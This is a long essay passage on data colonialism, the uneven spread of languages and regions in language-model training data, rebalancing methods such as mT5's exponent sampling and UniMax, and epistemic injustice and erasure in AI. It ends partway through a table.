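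Physical violence occurs elsewhere in the industry. Some minerals in computers come from mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo that use forced labour. This is a strong reason to criticise how companies buy hardware, but the mines would be just as violent if the computers held no personal data.

The absence of settlers is less of a problem for the thesis, since, as Tuck and Yang recognise, some colonisers took goods and labour without staying. Race is harder for it to explain. Couldry and Mejias cite the historian Patrick Wolfe's remark that colonisers set out to create wealth and not a racial doctrine. On this view, racism served to justify extraction and could take other forms later. They also hold that racial inequality is inherent in today's data practices and expect the data industry to create further divisions between people. Yet the running app collects the same measurements from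 a white runner and a Black one. Differences in treatment appear mainly when police, lenders or employers use the data, so Mohamed and colleagues' account of oppression explains more about race than a theory of collection can.

### Consent and benefit

Many people click "agree" and like what they get in return. Couldry and Mejias told D'Alton that these users may benefit from the system. Better-off users can call a driver through an app without having to drive for one, and they never see the violent videos that a badly paid worker in the Philippines has removed. These benefits do little to refute the comparison with colonialism, because some people in every colony also benefited from colonial rule.

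Couldry and Mejias also consider consent to continuous monitoring "beside the point". The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, relies on consent, but they argue that companies often obtain it through market pressure. Their better reason is that much of the data that affects people is about somebody else. Suppose a lender studies the records of 10,000 customers who agreed to share them and finds that owners of a certain cheap phone often repay late. The lender can then turn down anyone who applies from that phone, including people who never agreed to share their own records.

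Legal scholars who don't write about colonialism have also concluded that individual consent cannot control large-scale data processing. Julie Cohen, an American law professor, has proposed limiting the combination of separate datasets, so that companies cannot draw conclusions people never agreed to. Couldry and Mejias think this does not go far enough, because companies could still collect the data. They argue that constant monitoring intrudes on the "space of the self", a basic integrity that people need before they can be free or choose anything.

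Consent may make little difference when a phone tracks its owner all day, but that is less plausible for a single dataset. If consent never mattered, a village that spent a month discussing a recording project, agreed the terms and kept the power to withdraw would be as colonised as one whose radio broadcasts a company had copied in secret. Most people would see a difference between those cases, and a theory of data colonialism should be able to explain it.

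The same problem arises with payment for data. Couldry and Mejias oppose paying individuals because they think it would make the collection seem legitimate. Ricaurte fears that payment would complete the submission of human life to corporate interests. Refusing payment is easier for someone with a good salary, and our speakers, who want a share of the licence fees for their recordings, might not be able to afford it. However, the critics have in mind individuals selling access to their lives, while the speakers would be bargaining as a group over something they had chosen to make.

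### Users in rich countries and companies in China

If taking data for profit is enough to count as colonialism, a banker in London who uses a running app lives under data colonialism too. Couldry and Mejias accept this, writing that extraction can happen wherever there is human life, though its effects are worse where it overlaps with the legacy of the old colonialism. In *Some thoughts on decolonizing data*, Mejias (2019) adds that even privileged people can learn from those who have resisted colonialism for centuries, and calls for solidarity between the two groups.

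This is close to what Tuck and Yang call colonial equivocation. When the same word covers both the banker and a Māori family under a welfare algorithm, readers can't tell from it what the family has to fear that the banker doesn't. Narrower theories avoid the problem. Michael Kwet uses "digital colonialism" for the power of American technology companies in the Global South, especially southern Africa. Mirca Madianou's "technocolonialism" is about humanitarian work, where aid organisations collect data from refugees and other people who depend on them. Couldry and Mejias reply that such theories struggle to account for poor people in rich countries, since companies and governments extract their data too. They make a fair point about where extraction happens, but that doesn't make extraction colonial everywhere it happens.

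Halkort, in *On the Coloniality of Data Relations*, calls for historically situated study instead, using early data collection in historical Palestine as a case. Couldry and Mejias agree that local histories matter. They believe the data industry wants to apply its methods everywhere, but deny that the results are the same everywhere. This distinction is sound, but researchers like Halkort must still do the harder work of establishing what happened in each place, because it can't be inferred from the industry's worldwide ambitions.

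China raises a different difficulty. Couldry and Mejias describe data colonialism as having two centres, China and the West, and their list of companies includes Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which meet their definition as easily as Google does. But a Chinese company that collects data from Chinese customers does not fit Maldonado-Torres's definition of colonialism, because no nation is ruling another. Chinese companies operating abroad are more likely to fit it, but in 2021 Couldry and Mejias noted that research on China's efforts in Africa and elsewhere in the Global South still had to be done.

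The concept of "internal colonisation" is more suitable for governments that use data against their own minorities. Ricaurte takes it from the Mexican sociologist Pablo González Casanova and applies it to governments, technocrats and academics in non-Western countries who adopt the dominant way of using data and reproduce colonial relations at home. The concept does not require a foreign power or a profit. It would also describe the New Zealand welfare programme, which Couldry and Mejias's definition covers less well because it emphasises converting life into data for profit.

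### Colonialism or data capitalism

Segura and Waisbord prefer the term "data capitalism" for the whole system, and terms such as "data extractivism" and "data exploitation" for its methods. But they too say that the system denies people their humanity by turning them into resources.

Their main evidence is that companies leave many people out. In 2015 only 54.4 per cent of Latin Americans used the internet, and access was spreading mostly among the better-off. They argue that companies determined to extract data from everyone would have connected the poor, but that companies are interested only in some populations. They add that Latin American states never built the large information systems that data surveillance in the United States depends on.

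Couldry and Mejias answer that this can change fast, as it did in China, and that American companies are already preparing for such a change by offering internet access in poorer countries and machine-learning expertise to Latin American welfare systems. The 2015 figure is also old. In any case, selectivity does not distinguish between the two descriptions, because colonial powers also put most effort into places with silver, good soil or a useful harbour, and neglected others.

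The more important disagreement is about history. Couldry and Mejias rely on scholars such as Sven Beckert, a historian of cotton, who places slavery and colonialism at the core of capitalism's development. If they are right, an account of the data industry that begins in Silicon Valley omits most of its history. Shoshana Zuboff, in her theory of "surveillance capitalism", treats the industry as a recent and deviant form of capitalism that reform could correct. Couldry and Mejias think the longer history rules out such an easy remedy.

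But an institution's origins do not determine what it is today. Factory managers learned from slave plantations, yet a modern factory may treat its workers decently or badly. To show that data collection is colonial now, rather than capitalist with colonial origins, a critic would need to identify something those origins still explain, such as who can refuse or who receives the profits. Kenya's English-speaking labellers are a partial example. In the case of the London banker, "data capitalism" explains as much as "data colonialism" with fewer assumptions.

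### The Doctrine of Discovery

In a workshop at the Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig compared today's data and AI systems with the Doctrine of Discovery (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Under this doctrine, which dates from fifteenth-century papal decrees, Christian rulers claimed lands that their explorers had "discovered", although other people already lived there. Craig traced the theme from the doctrine to the 1840s, when British rule in New Zealand began, then to surveys of Māori families and kin groups, and on to the present. The land was surveyed, mapped and taken, and its value went elsewhere. She says the same is happening with data, and warns that companies will sell Māori knowledge and genealogy back to Māori.

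Schmitt had argued from the other side that a survey gave Europeans title to land. In New Zealand the survey was itself data collection, not just an analogy for it. Officials needed maps and records before they could divide up land and sell it. The term "colonial data" describes these records literally, without relying on a comparison between apps and armies.

The comparison is weaker for AI companies. They don't claim title by discovery, and Craig's remarks about them are a warning of what will happen if Māori keep giving their data away. To link a particular model to colonial extraction, someone would have to trace colonial records, or knowledge that outsiders took without permission, into its training data and find out who earns money from the model.

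Craig's proposal does not depend on that link. At Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place in the Wairarapa region, she and others are working out how to recover data that outsiders have taken about their land and water, and how to store it on their own land. She has called a gathering there for 11 to 13 December to discuss the doctrine and its effect on Māori data. Someone who holds an old survey of the Wairarapa can give the people there a copy and a say in its use without accepting that a running app is colonial.

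## How unevenly training data cover the world, and what rebalancing can do

The common complaint that training data "represent" some peoples badly is ambiguous, because "represent" can mean at least five different things. Amber Craig, for example, wants to recover colonial surveys of Māori land that officials wrote in English and took away. Someone counting how much Māori data an archive holds could reasonably include these surveys or leave them out.

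Suppose a crawler searches for text connected to the 50,000 speakers of our invented language. It finds a missionary's translation of the Gospel of Mark, which is text *in their language*. The website of a hotel in the market town, written in English for tourists, is text *from their region*. A foreign anthropologist's thesis is text *about them*. A speaker who moved to London writes a football blog in English, which is text *by them*, although it is not in their language, from their region or about them. The speakers' association has also released some folk tales on terms it can enforce. A developer who follows those terms uses the tales *with their authority*.

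A program can guess a web page's language from its letters and common words, and can sometimes infer its region from the web address and its subject from the vocabulary. Researchers who count billions of pages therefore measure language, region and sometimes subject. But authors seldom state on the page which people they belong to, and hardly ever whether a community agreed to the page's use. The decolonial complaint is mostly about authorship and authority, so even very good counts can support it only indirectly.

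### Counting by language

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and few of them have much text online. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, found that 53 of the 341 active Wikipedias in June 2025 were in African languages. English had just over 10 per cent of the 65 million articles, German had 4.6 per cent, and the 53 African editions together had less than 5 per cent.

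The wider web is more lopsided. FineWeb-2, an open collection of non-English web pages used to train multilingual models, contains more than 4 billion documents. Of these, 605 million are in Russian and 332 million in French, while all African languages together make up less than 0.5 per cent, or fewer than about 25 million. The African-language text is also unevenly divided. Among African languages, Egyptian Arabic ranks first on Wikipedia, and Moroccan Arabic ranks first in FineWeb-2. Afrikaans, which developed from the Dutch of European settlers, is second in both. Swahili, the most widely spoken indigenous African language, is third in one and fourth in the other.

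These figures measure only the amount of text in a language, not the other four things. A Swahili page counts whether a teacher in Mombasa or a church in Texas wrote it, but nothing a Kenyan columnist writes in English counts. Táíwò, who objects to treating English as foreign to the Africans who write it, could fairly call this an undercount of African writing.

Language models usually perform better in languages with more available text. Azime and colleagues ranked 14 African languages by their amount of FineWeb-2 text, and again by how close the scores of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, came to its English scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation. The researchers treat these results cautiously because they cover only 14 languages. Google's Gemini 2.0 did worse than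 they expected at translation in Amharic and Yoruba. They suspect that the model splits Amharic's script into awkward pieces, and they attribute the Yoruba result to known faults in the test.

The amount of text online doesn't determine the size of the gap, either. On a set of seven tasks, Google's open model Gemma 2 averaged 80.6 in English and 43.5 in the African languages, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 and 67.0. Newer models have since replaced both. Azime and colleagues think that companies with closed models may have better or larger training sets than the public ones. Counts of public collections may therefore not describe what those models learned from.

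### Locating documents by web address

Counting documents by language groups a newspaper from Mexico with one from Spain. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to separate documents by country. They combined FineWeb-2 with FineWeb, its English counterpart, for a total of 30.9 billion documents, and wrote a program that assigns each document a country from its web address alone.

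The program first looks for an explicit setting in the address, such as "country=ca". If there is none, it checks the site against a table of 1.3 million address patterns, which the researchers built from past crawls. If nothing matches, it uses clues such as "/jp/" or an ending such as .de. It ignores endings that people use far outside their home country, including .ai, which belongs to the Caribbean island of Anguilla.

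The method assigned a country to 25.61 per cent of the documents. The researchers placed only 7.7 per cent in their highest confidence class. In a sample from that class, the assigned country matched the server's location in 22 per cent of cases and the page's declared region in 41 per cent. Not every mismatch is an error, since a Nairobi newspaper may rent a server in Frankfurt. But the researchers rightly warn that such a label does not identify where an author lives or which culture they belong to.

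The missing three quarters can also distort comparisons between countries. The largest group of documents that share a language and a country is English from the United Kingdom, with 1.33 billion, ahead of English from the United States. This is probably because British sites often end in .uk, while American ones usually end in .com, which doesn't identify a country.

Al Ghussin and colleagues report that the best-covered region has over 100 times as many documents as the worst-covered. By their figures, Central Asia has about 21 million documents in all languages, and British English alone has more than 60 times as many. Some of this gap may come from how people name their websites, but hardly all of it.

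The researchers also wanted to know what the documents were about. They divided the collection into locales, which are combinations of a language and a country, such as Arabic from Egypt, and kept the 5,954 that had at least 500 usable documents. For each locale, one program grouped up to 10,000 documents into topics such as "Restaurant Dining". Other programs then filed each topic under one of 14 cultural categories, which include knowledge, dialects, relationships, and norms and morals. With 19 world regions, this makes 266 cells. Every cell passed the threshold of 50 documents, so at this scale no region lacked text in any category. (About a fifth of the cells had no benchmark, which is a separate problem.)

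The result is weaker than it sounds. Two people categorised 100 of the topics by hand, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They never settled on a category for 15 of the topics. For the other 85, the automatic label matched theirs 22.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then reassigned topics at random to match that error rate, repeated this 1,000 times, and found all 266 cells still above the threshold every time. The finding is robust, as they say, but if scrambling the topics makes no difference, it shows only that every region has plenty of documents, not that those documents contain the region's norms or relationships.

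An earlier version of the analysis, which included only about one in 50 of the English documents, showed the entire Caribbean as a blind spot. In the full collection, English text from the Caribbean rose from 1.4 million documents to 66.5 million, and the blind spot disappeared. Text in the region's other main languages stayed at 3.6 million documents, about 5 per cent of the regional total. English is an official language in Jamaica and Barbados, so the English text is not necessarily foreign, but it does little for someone on Saint-Martin who reads French. The collection has only 562 French documents from Saint-Martin, too few to pass the threshold in 10 of the 14 categories.

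The same correction, which restored the missing English documents, raised the collection's total from 5.5 billion to 30.9 billion documents, so English must account for at least 82 per cent. The African languages that Azime and colleagues counted account for fewer than one document in a thousand.

Counts for small locales are the least reliable. In 34 per cent of locales, more than half of the documents come from a single domain. In 83 of these locales, all documents come from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm that publishes machine translations, so the counts reflect one webmaster's choices more than the population's interests.

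Counting documents by locale can also give a different result from counting them by language. Chichewa from Malawi has only 546 documents in the collection and falls short in every category. Azime and colleagues place the same language, which they call Nyanja, among the 15 African languages most ready for AI safety tests. Their assessment also considered translation quality, number of speakers and national AI policies. The two results are compatible if most Chichewa pages have web addresses that indicate no country, or a country other than Malawi.

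Dividing a language by country is still useful, because a developer cannot assume that more English data will cover every place where people write English. Al Ghussin and colleagues found a distance of 0.071 between the topic mixes of Indian and American English, on a scale from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. By comparison, the distance between two random halves of a single locale's documents was below 0.002 in 95 per cent of cases. Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic were slightly further apart, at 0.079. These numbers depend on the same shaky topic labels, but the differences remained under all the random reassignments.

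FineWeb-CLaR thus measures text in a language and, for a quarter of the documents, a rough connection to a region. It doesn't measure text about a people, since an Egyptian sports page may be about Liverpool. Maps of Wikipedia come closer because they locate articles by subject, so an article on a Kenyan town counts even if a German wrote it. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) cites studies that found a large share of the articles with map coordinates in North America and Western Europe and few in much of Africa.

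There is less evidence on authorship. Ziems and colleagues cite research showing that a small, active minority of users writes most web content, and that people from rich, educated Western societies are overrepresented in that minority. None of these studies measures how much of the text communities have authorised developers to use. For an ordinary crawl, the share would probably be close to zero, because crawlers don't ask communities for permission.

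### American English as the default

The English documents are uneven too. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) counts 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "organize" and "organise", in six collections of training text. The American share of a pair is the percentage of its occurrences that use the American form. For spelling, this share ranged from 73 per cent on Wikipedia to 87 per cent in a collection of books. For differences of vocabulary, such as "truck" and "lorry", it ranged from 61 to 75 per cent.

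Word pairs miss differences in grammar and phrasing, so Nayeem and Rafiei also compared how often short phrases from the texts appear in American and British books. This method correctly distinguished HuffPost articles from BBC ones 93 per cent of the time, and it also showed an American majority in every collection.

The pattern continues in the data developers use after pretraining to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Nayeem and Rafiei examined 21 public datasets of this kind and found 28.9 million uses of the paired forms, 76 per cent of them American. The share was 65 per cent in the least American dataset and 87 per cent in the data on safety preferences, where people judge which of two answers is less harmful. The models they tested wrote American English unless told otherwise, and some still tended to use American forms when asked for British English.

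The study measures which variety of English a text uses, not where the text comes from or who wrote it. A Mumbai newspaper that prints "organise" counts as British, and a Nigerian novelist with a New York editor counts as American. Nayeem and Rafiei point out that colonial expansion brought British conventions into schools, courts and government offices in India and Nigeria. The study therefore compares two Western standards, and a word that only Nigerians use is on neither list. American English came first in the study, whereas British English came first in the locale counts, although both describe much the same web. Spelling can identify American English on a .com page whose address doesn't indicate a country.

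### Giving a small language more weight

Developers have little influence over what people put online, but they decide how often a model sees it. They can give a small language extra weight, as with the encyclopedia in the earlier example. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, used a common formula to train a Google model on 101 languages:

p(L) ∝ |L|^α

Here p(L) is the probability of drawing the next document from language L, |L| is the number of documents in that language, and α is an exponent between 0 and 1. If α is 1, each language gets training time in proportion to its size. If α is 0, every language gets the same amount. Values in between reduce the weight of large languages much more than that of small ones. Xue and colleagues chose 0.3.

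mC4, the web text used to train mT5, contains roughly 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Javanese, an Indonesian language with tens of millions of speakers. Ziems and colleagues give 2.7 trillion tokens for English but only 600,000 for Javanese, which makes the Javanese corpus look 500 times smaller than it is. The original mC4 table lists about 600,000 *pages* of Javanese, so somebody seems to have copied the wrong column.

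English has 3,067 million pages in mC4, or about 5,100 for every page of Javanese. The exponent changes that ratio as follows:

3,067,000,000^0.3 ≈ 702

600,000^0.3 ≈ 54

702 ÷ 54 ≈ 13

The model is therefore trained on about 13 English pages for each Javanese page instead of 5,100. If these were the only two languages, Javanese would rise from 0.02 per cent of the training to about 7 per cent. In mT5 itself, which covers about a hundred other languages as well, English received 5.67 per cent and Javanese 0.43 per cent, the same ratio. An exponent of 0.7, which Google had used for an earlier model, would give a ratio of about 390 to 1.

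Rebalancing increased the share of Javanese in mT5's training data by repeating the same text. Xue and colleagues trained the model on about 1 trillion tokens, of which 0.43 per cent, or 4.3 billion, were Javanese. The Javanese corpus has only 0.3 billion tokens, so the model was trained on it about 14 times over. Training used about 57 billion of the 2,733 billion English tokens, leaving 98 per cent of the English text unused.

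This kind of rebalancing helps. Xue and colleagues tested other exponents on a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the Russian score from 81.5 to 82.8 but lowered the Swahili score from 75.4 to 70.6. Lowering it to 0.2 raised the Urdu score by 0.4 points but reduced other scores. English performance was not much worse in the shared model. On a test of English reading, the smallest mT5 scored 84.7, against 87.2 for a similar model trained only on English, and the gap between the largest versions was 0.6 points.

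### The limits of repetition

Fourteen repeats are few for this formula. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) calculated in *UNIMAX* that it repeats the smallest corpora in mC4 more than 100 times. A model trained on the same pages that often starts to memorise them, which makes it worse at handling new text and more likely to reproduce private details. In Yoruba, the language with the smallest corpus in their study, the researchers saw no obvious sign of memorisation in a large model, a weak sign in a bigger one and a clear sign in the biggest. Repetition is therefore likely to become less useful as models grow.

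Their alternative, UniMax, divides the training budget evenly among languages but limits how often any corpus can repeat. Suppose a developer has a budget of 90 billion tokens, three languages with 1, 10 and 1,000 billion tokens, and a limit of four passes. An even split would give each language 30 billion. The smallest can supply only 4 billion, which leaves 86 billion for the other two, or 43 billion each. The middle language can supply only 40 billion, which leaves 46 billion for the largest. With the exponent of 0.3, the three would have received about 8, 16 and 65 billion.

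UniMax thus takes training time from both the smallest and the largest language and gives it to the one in the middle. Chinese is in this middle position in mC4. English has 70 times as much text, and mT5 trained on 3.4 times as much English as Chinese, while UniMax would train on the two equally if its limit on repetition allowed. Chung and colleagues found that models trained with UniMax were better on average at answering questions in nine languages. The smallest languages get less training time than under the formula, but this doesn't necessarily make the model worse at them, because it would have spent that time on pages it had already read many times.

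Repetition also multiplies mistakes. Software labels the language of each page, and it is least reliable for small languages. Only 40 per cent of the documents that mC4 listed as Marathi, which tens of millions of Indians speak, turned out to be well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages and the rest were not language at all. When Chung and colleagues demanded more certainty from the software, they lost 86 per cent of the Welsh documents and 85 per cent of the Sindhi ones. They inspected several hundred documents and saw clearly fewer wrong labels, so many of the small corpora had been smaller than the official counts suggested. (Pretraining filters remove still more text, for other reasons.)

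Of the five things, sampling affects only how much text in a language a model is trained on. If a missionary wrote most of the online text in our invented language, the formula gives more weight to the missionary's writing. A developer could apply an exponent to countries instead of languages, but would first have to decide what to do with the three quarters of documents whose country is unknown.

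### Translating, generating and collecting text

Beyond a certain point, a small language needs new text. The cheapest way to get it is machine translation, which needs little more than computing time once a translation model exists. Ziems and colleagues describe a project that translated the FineWeb collection into several languages for pretraining, and other projects that translated the instructions used to train assistants.

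Xue and colleagues measured how much translated training examples help models answer questions in languages other than English. They trained models of different sizes on English examples alone, on English examples plus machine translations, and on examples originally written in the other languages. They used the TyDi QA test, for which native speakers wrote questions in their own languages, and scored each answer out of 100 by its overlap with the correct one.

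| Training examples for the question task | Smallest mT5 | Largest mT5 |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 35.2 | 80.8 |
| English plus machine translations | 48.2 | 82.8 |
| Examples in all the test languages | 73.0 | 88.5 |

Translated examples improved the smallest model's score by 13 points and the largest's by 2, while examples from native speakers improved them by 38 and 8. Xue and colleagues took the narrowing gap as a sign that developers of large models might avoid the cost of collecting data in many languages. But even with the largest model, native speakers' examples added nearly four times as much as translations. Both models are now old, and the test covered training for one task, so the exact gains will differ today.

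Translation adds text in a language without changing what the text is about. A million American web pages translated into Javanese are still about American schools, sports and lawsuits. Ziems and colleagues add that translated text has unnatural patterns, known as "translationese", and often lacks the context a local writer would supply. Translation is also least reliable for the languages where developers need it most. Azime and colleagues found that models had more difficulty translating into African languages than with the other six tasks they examined.

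Synthetic text, which a model writes from scratch, also costs little. Stanford's Alpaca, for example, learned to follow instructions from text that GPT-3.5 had generated. A developer could ask a model for 10,000 stories set in a Javanese village, which would add text about Javanese people and in their language, but none written by them. The model can only recombine what it learned from existing Javanese pages and from what people wrote about Java in other languages. Such stories might teach a smaller model grammar or how to hold a conversation, but they can't include a planting custom that nobody has written down. If outsiders' accounts of the village are wrong, the 10,000 stories will repeat the errors.

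Ziems and colleagues also note that when developers use synthetic judgments instead of human ones to decide which answers are good, the decisions move from the many people who contribute data to the few who write the judging model's instructions. This may save money, but it makes matters worse for a people whose complaint is about authority.

Collecting new data is slow and expensive by comparison. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, creates text datasets, and African Next Voices records speech. In our invented case, the 500 hours of recordings contain about 4 million words, at 130 words a minute. If a transcriber needs five hours for each recorded hour, transcribing them all takes 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person. The resulting text is far smaller than mC4's Javanese corpus, which has 300 million tokens and is one of the smaller corpora in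 mC4.

A small amount of careful work can be enough for a particular purpose. In the 2022 paper *A few thousand translations go a long way!*, which Azime and colleagues cite, David Adelani and many colleagues from Masakhane used human translations of African news to improve models that had already learned from large multilingual collections. These translations avoid many of the faults of machine output, but a translated news story mainly provides text in a language, and whether it is also about Africans depends on which stories the translators receive.

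Collection is the only one of the three methods that can change all five things, but whether it does depends on what the speakers say. If our speakers read translated English sentences aloud, the recordings will have their voices and accents but somebody else's thoughts. Recordings of them talking about their crops, illnesses and quarrels would also be about their own lives and in their own words. This speech may be harder to transcribe, but it is the kind a clinic line would need.

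It also matters which members of a group take part. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that a German non-profit started in 2022, collected conversations in 35 languages from more than 13,000 people. Half of the material was in English, and the annotators were 89 per cent male, with a median age of 26. Researchers at Oxford recruited more deliberately for the PRISM dataset, paying people from 33 underrepresented countries. But they recruited through an online work platform, which leaves out anyone who doesn't use one. In our case, recruiting by smartphone would mostly reach people in the market town.

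Translation may be good enough for a chatbot that explains algebra in Javanese, and paying for new recordings would be a poor use of money. But if the chatbot is meant to explain how Javanese farmers decide when to plant, its developer will have to ask farmers. In either case, who controls the resulting data is a separate question. Speakers who spend months recording their own stories in their own language may sign away every right to them or keep those rights, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has done with its recordings.

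## When leaving knowledge out is an injustice

A critic who calls a gap in the data unjust has to explain what was wrong with how it arose or with its consequences. French web text from Saint-Martin is scarce, for example, but that doesn't show that anybody has wronged the island's French speakers, who may prefer to talk rather than publish.

Philosophers use the term epistemic injustice for a wrong done to people as knowers. An official who ignores an elder's flood warning because she is old and cannot read wrongs her in this way. A thief who takes her radio also wrongs her, but not as a knower. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term and described its two best-known forms in a 2007 book. The idea is older, and the encyclopedia article *Epistemic injustice* names Anna Julia Cooper, who wrote in 1892 about the position of Black women, as a forerunner.

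### Kinds of epistemic injustice

Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, express it as a deficit:

Δ = |I* − I|

I* is the ideal condition (how reliable the speaker is) and I is the actual one (how much others believe her). Suppose villagers and townspeople both transcribe recordings for our invented speech dataset, and 90 per cent of each group's transcripts are accurate. If the manager accepts 90 per cent of the townspeople's transcripts but only 60 per cent of the villagers', the villagers have a deficit of 30 percentage points. This is testimonial injustice if the manager distrusts villagers. If the manager's software garbled their files, the same deficit would involve no prejudice. Quaresmini and colleagues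 accept that the size of the deficit does not by itself explain what is wrong with it.

Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a group has had little say in forming society's concepts, so its members lack a concept for an important part of their lives and struggle to understand or explain it. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, an American who left a university job in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist, so Wood gave "personal reasons" when she applied for unemployment benefit, and officials turned her down. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl find a similar danger in systems that show each person something different. If a recruitment site offers older women fewer well-paid jobs, each woman sees only her own list and can't compare it with anyone else's, so she may never discover that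 there is a pattern to name.

The American philosopher Kristie Dotson added contributory injustice, in which a group has the concepts it needs but others refuse to use them. This would happen if our speakers told the engineers that a change of tone changes the word, and the engineers left out the tone marks anyway because their software had no place for them. If the engineers had never heard about the tones, they would be acting from ignorance rather than refusal. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) quote the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni's broader complaint that the world has treated African scholars as "hunter-gatherers of raw data" while scholars in Europe and North America turn the data into theories.

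Epistemicide, a term from the Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos, is the destruction of a way of knowing. Deleting the Kenyan elders' forecasts from a training set would not be epistemicide, because the elders would still have them. A land registry could do more damage in a district where old people teach the young its boundaries by walking them together. If officials started to accept only surveyed coordinates as evidence, a walk would no longer settle disputes, people would stop walking, and two generations later nobody would know the route. Knowledge can also disappear without anyone suppressing it. The charcoal burners who felled the Kenyan acacias were not attacking the elders' forecasting, so "epistemicide" is too strong a word for such a loss.

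### What makes an absence wrong

One possible reason to call it an injustice is that people have a right to be heard. This fits the villagers whose transcripts the manager rejects, because they took part and deserved a fair hearing. It is less convincing for training data in general. Nobody has a right to have every blog post they write included in a language model's training data, and a post that a filter drops is still online for people to read. The claim is stronger when an institution uses the data to make decisions about people. If our clinic plans its services from the calls its recogniser could transcribe, patients whose speech it couldn't handle can fairly complain that nobody listened to them.

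The clinic's data matter more than a missing football blog because leaving them out could do more harm. A recogniser that mishears "chest pain" could lead to someone's death. But people can suffer harm without injustice, for example if a flood closed the road before the team could reach the most remote villages. Injustice can also occur without further harm, as when a jury disbelieves a truthful witness because she is poor but still reaches the right verdict on other evidence.

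Decolonial writers put more weight on history. If our language has few recordings because of colonial schools, the gap continues an old wrong, and its history helps to show who should repair it. The gap may be nobody's fault if it exists because the market is small. But some epistemic injustices have no history of oppression behind them. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) gives the example of someone who has washed the dishes and can prove it, but whose housemate dismisses the evidence because "she never cleans up". This is a small injustice between two people who may be equals in every other respect.

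### A group that prefers to stay out

Suppose colonial police once banned the ceremonies where our speakers' initiates sing their secret songs, and the community has kept the songs out of every archive since. As a result, the recogniser works badly on old ritual words that people also use to describe illness. Despite the history of suppression and some harm, leaving the songs out of the dataset is not an injustice, though including them against the singers' wishes would be.

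So neither history nor harm is enough to make an absence wrong. A right to be heard explains this case better, since people can choose not to use it. Similarly, according to the reading notes in jzhao.xyz's *hermeneutical injustice*, this kind of injustice always involves powerlessness, and someone who can opt out does not suffer it.

The deficit formula needs an exception for knowledge that its holders do not want to share. For contributory injustice, Quaresmini and colleagues define the ideal condition as one in which society takes up all of a marginalised group's interpretative resources. By that definition, the community's secrecy about its songs would count as a deficit, and a company that leaked them would reduce that deficit.

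A refusal can also result from injustice. Dotson describes "testimonial smothering", in which speakers hold back because they expect a hostile or incompetent audience. If our speakers refuse to record their plant medicines because the last researchers published them without permission, their choice is real, but their options were bad. We can ask whether they would still refuse if they trusted the people asking. They would still refuse to record the songs, because the rule about initiation has nothing to do with the researchers. They might agree to record the medicines, in which case earlier researchers are to blame for the gap. It also matters whether everyone affected had a say, not only the town's leaders.

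Leaving knowledge out of data is unjust when people would have contributed it but others shut them out or discounted them for a bad reason. It is also unjust when others use the incomplete data to make decisions about people who had no say in it.

### Generative hermeneutical erasure

Mollema looks beyond the gap in the data to what happens when people rely on the model, and calls the result "generative hermeneutical erasure". The argument starts from the Western skew of training data, which makes Western concepts the most probable ones in a model's answers. These answers appear neutral, a "view from nowhere". As people use the model for study and everyday questions, they explain their lives less often in local concepts, which eventually drop out of use.

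Mollema draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared some of our certainties to hinges because they must stay fixed for us to question or doubt other things. If a community loses a concept that served as a hinge, it also loses the questions that depended on it.

The main example comes from the Akan people of Ghana. In Akan thought, *okra* is what gives life to the body, and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance that a father passes to his children. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body and how fatherhood shapes children, along with two similar questions. None of the answers used the Akan concepts. Mollema objects that ChatGPT doesn't use *okra* to explain anything unless someone asks, though it may well be able to define the term.

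This differs from misrepresenting a people. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) uses the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for a model's lack of the frameworks needed to understand people's experiences. Mollema gives the example of a generated picture of Spanish conquistadors smiling beside Aztec warriors. The picture misrepresents the conquest, but someone who knows the history can laugh at it. Erasure would mean that people could no longer see what was wrong.

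Mollema considers the objection that the marginalised and the dominant share much of their knowledge, such as what an empty fuel gauge means or when to take an umbrella. Mollema replies that models repeat this shared knowledge because it is frequent, and suppress knowledge that is rare and has no Western counterpart. This clarifies what Mollema thinks is at risk, but it doesn't show that anyone is losing it. A biology textbook written in Accra would probably not mention *okra* either, and Akan ideas have survived even though many biology textbooks leave them out.

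Some evidence suggests that AI can change how people write. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which Indians and Americans wrote about cultural topics with the same AI autocomplete. The similarity between the two groups' texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, almost entirely because the Indians moved towards American style. But a change of style during an experiment does not show that people lose concepts, so researchers would have to follow the same communities for years to test Mollema's prediction.

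### How to test a claim of erasure

In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) examined nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that most left out information a reader would need in order to check the claim. They propose that anyone alleging erasure should specify six things. Their example is a program that summarises a news story about a killing by police and writes that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting".

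| What the critic must specify | In the police example |
|---|---|
| Target: who or what disappears | The officers' role in the death |
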